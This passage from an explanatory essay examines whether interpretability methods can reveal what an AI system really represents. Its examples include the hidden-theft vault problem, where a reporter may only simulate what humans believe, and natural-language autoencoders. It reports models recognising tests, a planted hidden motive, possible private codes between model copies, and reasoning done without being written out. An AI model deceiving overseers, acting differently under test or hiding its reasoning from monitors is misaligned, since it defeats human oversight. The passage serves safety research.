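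A score that averages over many inputs is least sensitive to rare events such as a theft. Representational similarity analysis would compare 499,500 pairs of clips, and only 4,985 of them, about 1%, include a tampered one. The predictor could therefore treat the tampered clips very differently from the way people do and hardly change the score. High-variance features also dominate both this method and centred kernel alignment. A feature that equals 1 in five of the 1,000 clips and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.005, while one that equals 1 in half the clips has a variance of 0.25, fifty times as much.

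The overseers could stage more thefts to balance the clips, but they would then choose the wrong variable if they relied on the comparison with the brain. Suppose the diamond is present in 50 of 100 clips, visibly gone in 25, and gone in the other 25 although the camera still shows it. The viewers believe it is present in 75 clips. If a patch of cortex represents this belief, a predictor variable for "viewers will think the diamond is there" correlates with it perfectly, while a variable for "the diamond is there" correlates at only 0.58. Choosing the variable that best matches the brain would therefore produce a human simulator. Training on human similarity judgements carries the same risk, because people who have been fooled will judge a real diamond and a faked signal as alike.

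Telling the viewers about the thefts beforehand would make their beliefs match the facts. But that works only for thefts someone already knows about, and the overseers could label those correctly themselves. Scanning people adds little when they can report the concept themselves, since a direct answer is cheaper and much less noisy.

A high score from an encoding model doesn't provide the translation either. The overseers need the weighted sum of the predictor's units that indicates whether the diamond is present, and they would have to find and test it separately.

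Reverse predictivity could help an overseer decide which units to examine. If the predictor has a unit for a kind of tampering that people have never thought of, brain activity should fail to predict that unit. But it would also fail to predict many irrelevant units, and the score doesn't show what any of them represents, so the overseer couldn't tell from the score whether an unfamiliar unit matters.

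Interventions could distinguish a variable that tracks the diamond from one that tracks what viewers believe, even if both fit all the labels and no hidden theft has been labeled. Suppose a thief has put a fake picture in front of the camera but hasn't yet taken the diamond, and the picture will later rip. The researchers set each variable in turn to "gone" and let the predictor continue. After the rip, the predicted video should show an empty pedestal if the variable tracks the diamond, and the diamond still in place if it tracks what viewers believe.

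A positive result would be good evidence, but a negative one would be ambiguous. The predictor might store the same fact in several places, so that changing one has no effect. Or the researchers might have changed a direction that was slightly off, an error that was enough to spoil the control of neurons in IT cortex. The test also depends on the truth eventually becoming visible. If a theft would never affect anything the camera records, changing the variable for it might not change the predicted video.

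### What the methods can't reach

Every comparison with a brain or with human judgements requires data from a human or an animal. Those data don't exist for a concept that no human has. If the system exploits physics that nobody understands, researchers can't scan someone who is thinking about that physics or ask them which of three examples of it is the odd one out.

Many of the human concepts that matter in oversight have little to do with visual cortex. A photograph of two people shaking hands doesn't show whether one of them is lying. Features for fur and faces in IT cortex are therefore poor evidence about how a system represents deception, consent or harm. The limited evidence on abstraction is discouraging, since the networks that Li and colleagues tested behaved less like human adults as tasks moved from objects towards relations. Sentences would be better test material than photographs.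 "The guard deceived the thief" and "the thief deceived the guard" contain the same words and differ only in who deceived whom, and an overseer needs a system that can tell them apart.

The methods also require access to a network's activations, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually lack for the leading closed ones. Outsiders can still study models whose weights are public, or give a closed model a behavioural test such as the odd-one-out task. But behaviour alone doesn't show which variables produced an answer, which was the problem in the vault example.

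### When overlap would help

Even so, overlap between a system's concepts and ours would make the reporter problem easier. The penalty on complexity failed because the translation might be very long. If the predictor had a variable close to our concept of a diamond, the translator might need only one weight per unit, while a simulator would still need a working model of how people interpret video. The penalty would then favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that the true correspondence between a strange model and everyday things may be obvious to people once they find it. That seems more likely if the two sets of concepts are close.

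Vision research offers some support for this. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a simple linear regression to recover the most important dimensions of people's concepts of everyday objects from most of the networks they tested, so the translation for those concepts is short. This is weak evidence about a system that plans thefts and counter-measures, but it makes very long translations for ordinary physical objects less likely.

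The advantage could disappear in a system that is good at predicting people, because such a system would need its own model of what people believe. A reporter could read the answer from that model instead of building one. "Viewers will think the diamond is there" might then be as easy to extract as "the diamond is there", so a penalty on complexity would no longer separate them. A model of people's beliefs is much more useful for negotiating, persuading or writing for people than for classifying photographs they have labelled, so overlap is less reassuring in the systems that most need oversight.

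### Chess concepts that people lacked

Chess has simple, fully known rules, and researchers can study systems that play it better than any human. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers tried to read human concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure outpost, from the network's layers. Accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

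Lomasov and colleagues interpret this drop in accuracy as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may instead be discarding information the network no longer needs once it has nearly selected a move. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both would make the human concept harder to read. Either way, a reporter that reads only the last layers could miss a concept that the network represented in earlier ones.

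*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

1. *Find candidate concepts.* AlphaZero considers many continuations of a position before it moves. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in its activations that scores the continuation it prefers above the ones it rejects, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines of play. Among the directions that meet this condition, they favoured those that use few units.
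2. *Keep the teachable ones.* They tested whether another AI system could learn the concept from examples.
3. *Keep the new ones.* They discarded concepts whose information was already present in human games.
4. *Teach people.* They gave strong players positions that illustrate a concept, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on other positions.

Researchers amplified concepts inside AlphaZero to test whether it uses them when it chooses moves. Most of the brain comparisons lack this kind of intervention.

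The players were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and all did better after studying the solutions. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues call the human study preliminary and small in the version published in *PNAS*, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Every player studied the solutions, so practice with unusual positions could account for some of the improvement. Better moves also don't prove that a player has acquired AlphaZero's concept, because a different idea could lead to the same move.

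The result still matters for oversight because it suggests that people may be able to learn a concept that nobody had before, so the lack of a human reference can be temporary. But the study had advantages that the vault lacks. The players were among the best in the world. They could also play through solutions from AlphaZero's analysis on a board, whereas overseers who suspect a hidden theft have no correct answers to check their judgment against.

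A player who has learned such a concept may still have no word for it, and Schut and colleagues remark that describing what AlphaZero knows may require new language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues propose a way to create such language. Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. People can then use the word in instructions. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's responses and another made them more varied.

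These demonstrations show that a new word can control a model precisely. But people already understand length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show that people could grasp a word for a concept only the machine has. The chess study is better evidence on that point, though it used worked examples instead of words.

### Translating activations into text

A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as what they reveal about the model's instructions. The main difficulty, according to *LatentQA*, is collecting activations paired with correct descriptions. Researchers can produce these pairs only when they already know what the activations contain, for example because they wrote the model's instructions. The decoder then has to generalise to cases where they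 don't know, which was also the hope for the reporter in the vault.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They use two further copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a passage of text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for making the squared error small:

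loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the text leaves out something that affects the activation, the reconstruction will usually be worse. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The explanations have led to discoveries that people could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was processing the questions as if they came from a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

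Researchers can also edit an explanation to test whether it describes something the model uses. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", Claude seemed to plan to rhyme it with "rabbit" before writing the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. Claude's next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. The researchers think the other attempts may have failed because the plan is spread over several words or matters more at another layer.

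The tests most relevant to oversight concern things a model represents but doesn't mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that explanations indicated Claude represented itself as being under test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believes. The researchers could only confirm that the measure fell, as expected, when they made the test material more realistic.

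In another test, the researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them. The explanations helped considerably, but the auditor still usually missed the motive.

The method avoids one cause of the human simulator, because its main training doesn't reward agreement with human labels, but the other problems remain. The loss doesn't require the reconstructor to interpret words as we do, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The explanations still sometimes contain invented details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the text. A reader can check such details against the text,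 but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

The loss also depends on variance, as similarity scores do. If a variable representing tampering accounted for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations, leaving it out of every explanation would lower the share explained by only 0.1 percentage points. Because the explanations are in ordinary language, the verbalizer also has to describe a concept that has no name at length, or use familiar words in an unfamiliar way, to convey it.

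Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, so applying it to every step of a long transcript is impractical.

Reading what a model writes is meanwhile becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that could improve safety within 18 months. The company now monitors models in use with tools based on translation into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary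 line of defence.
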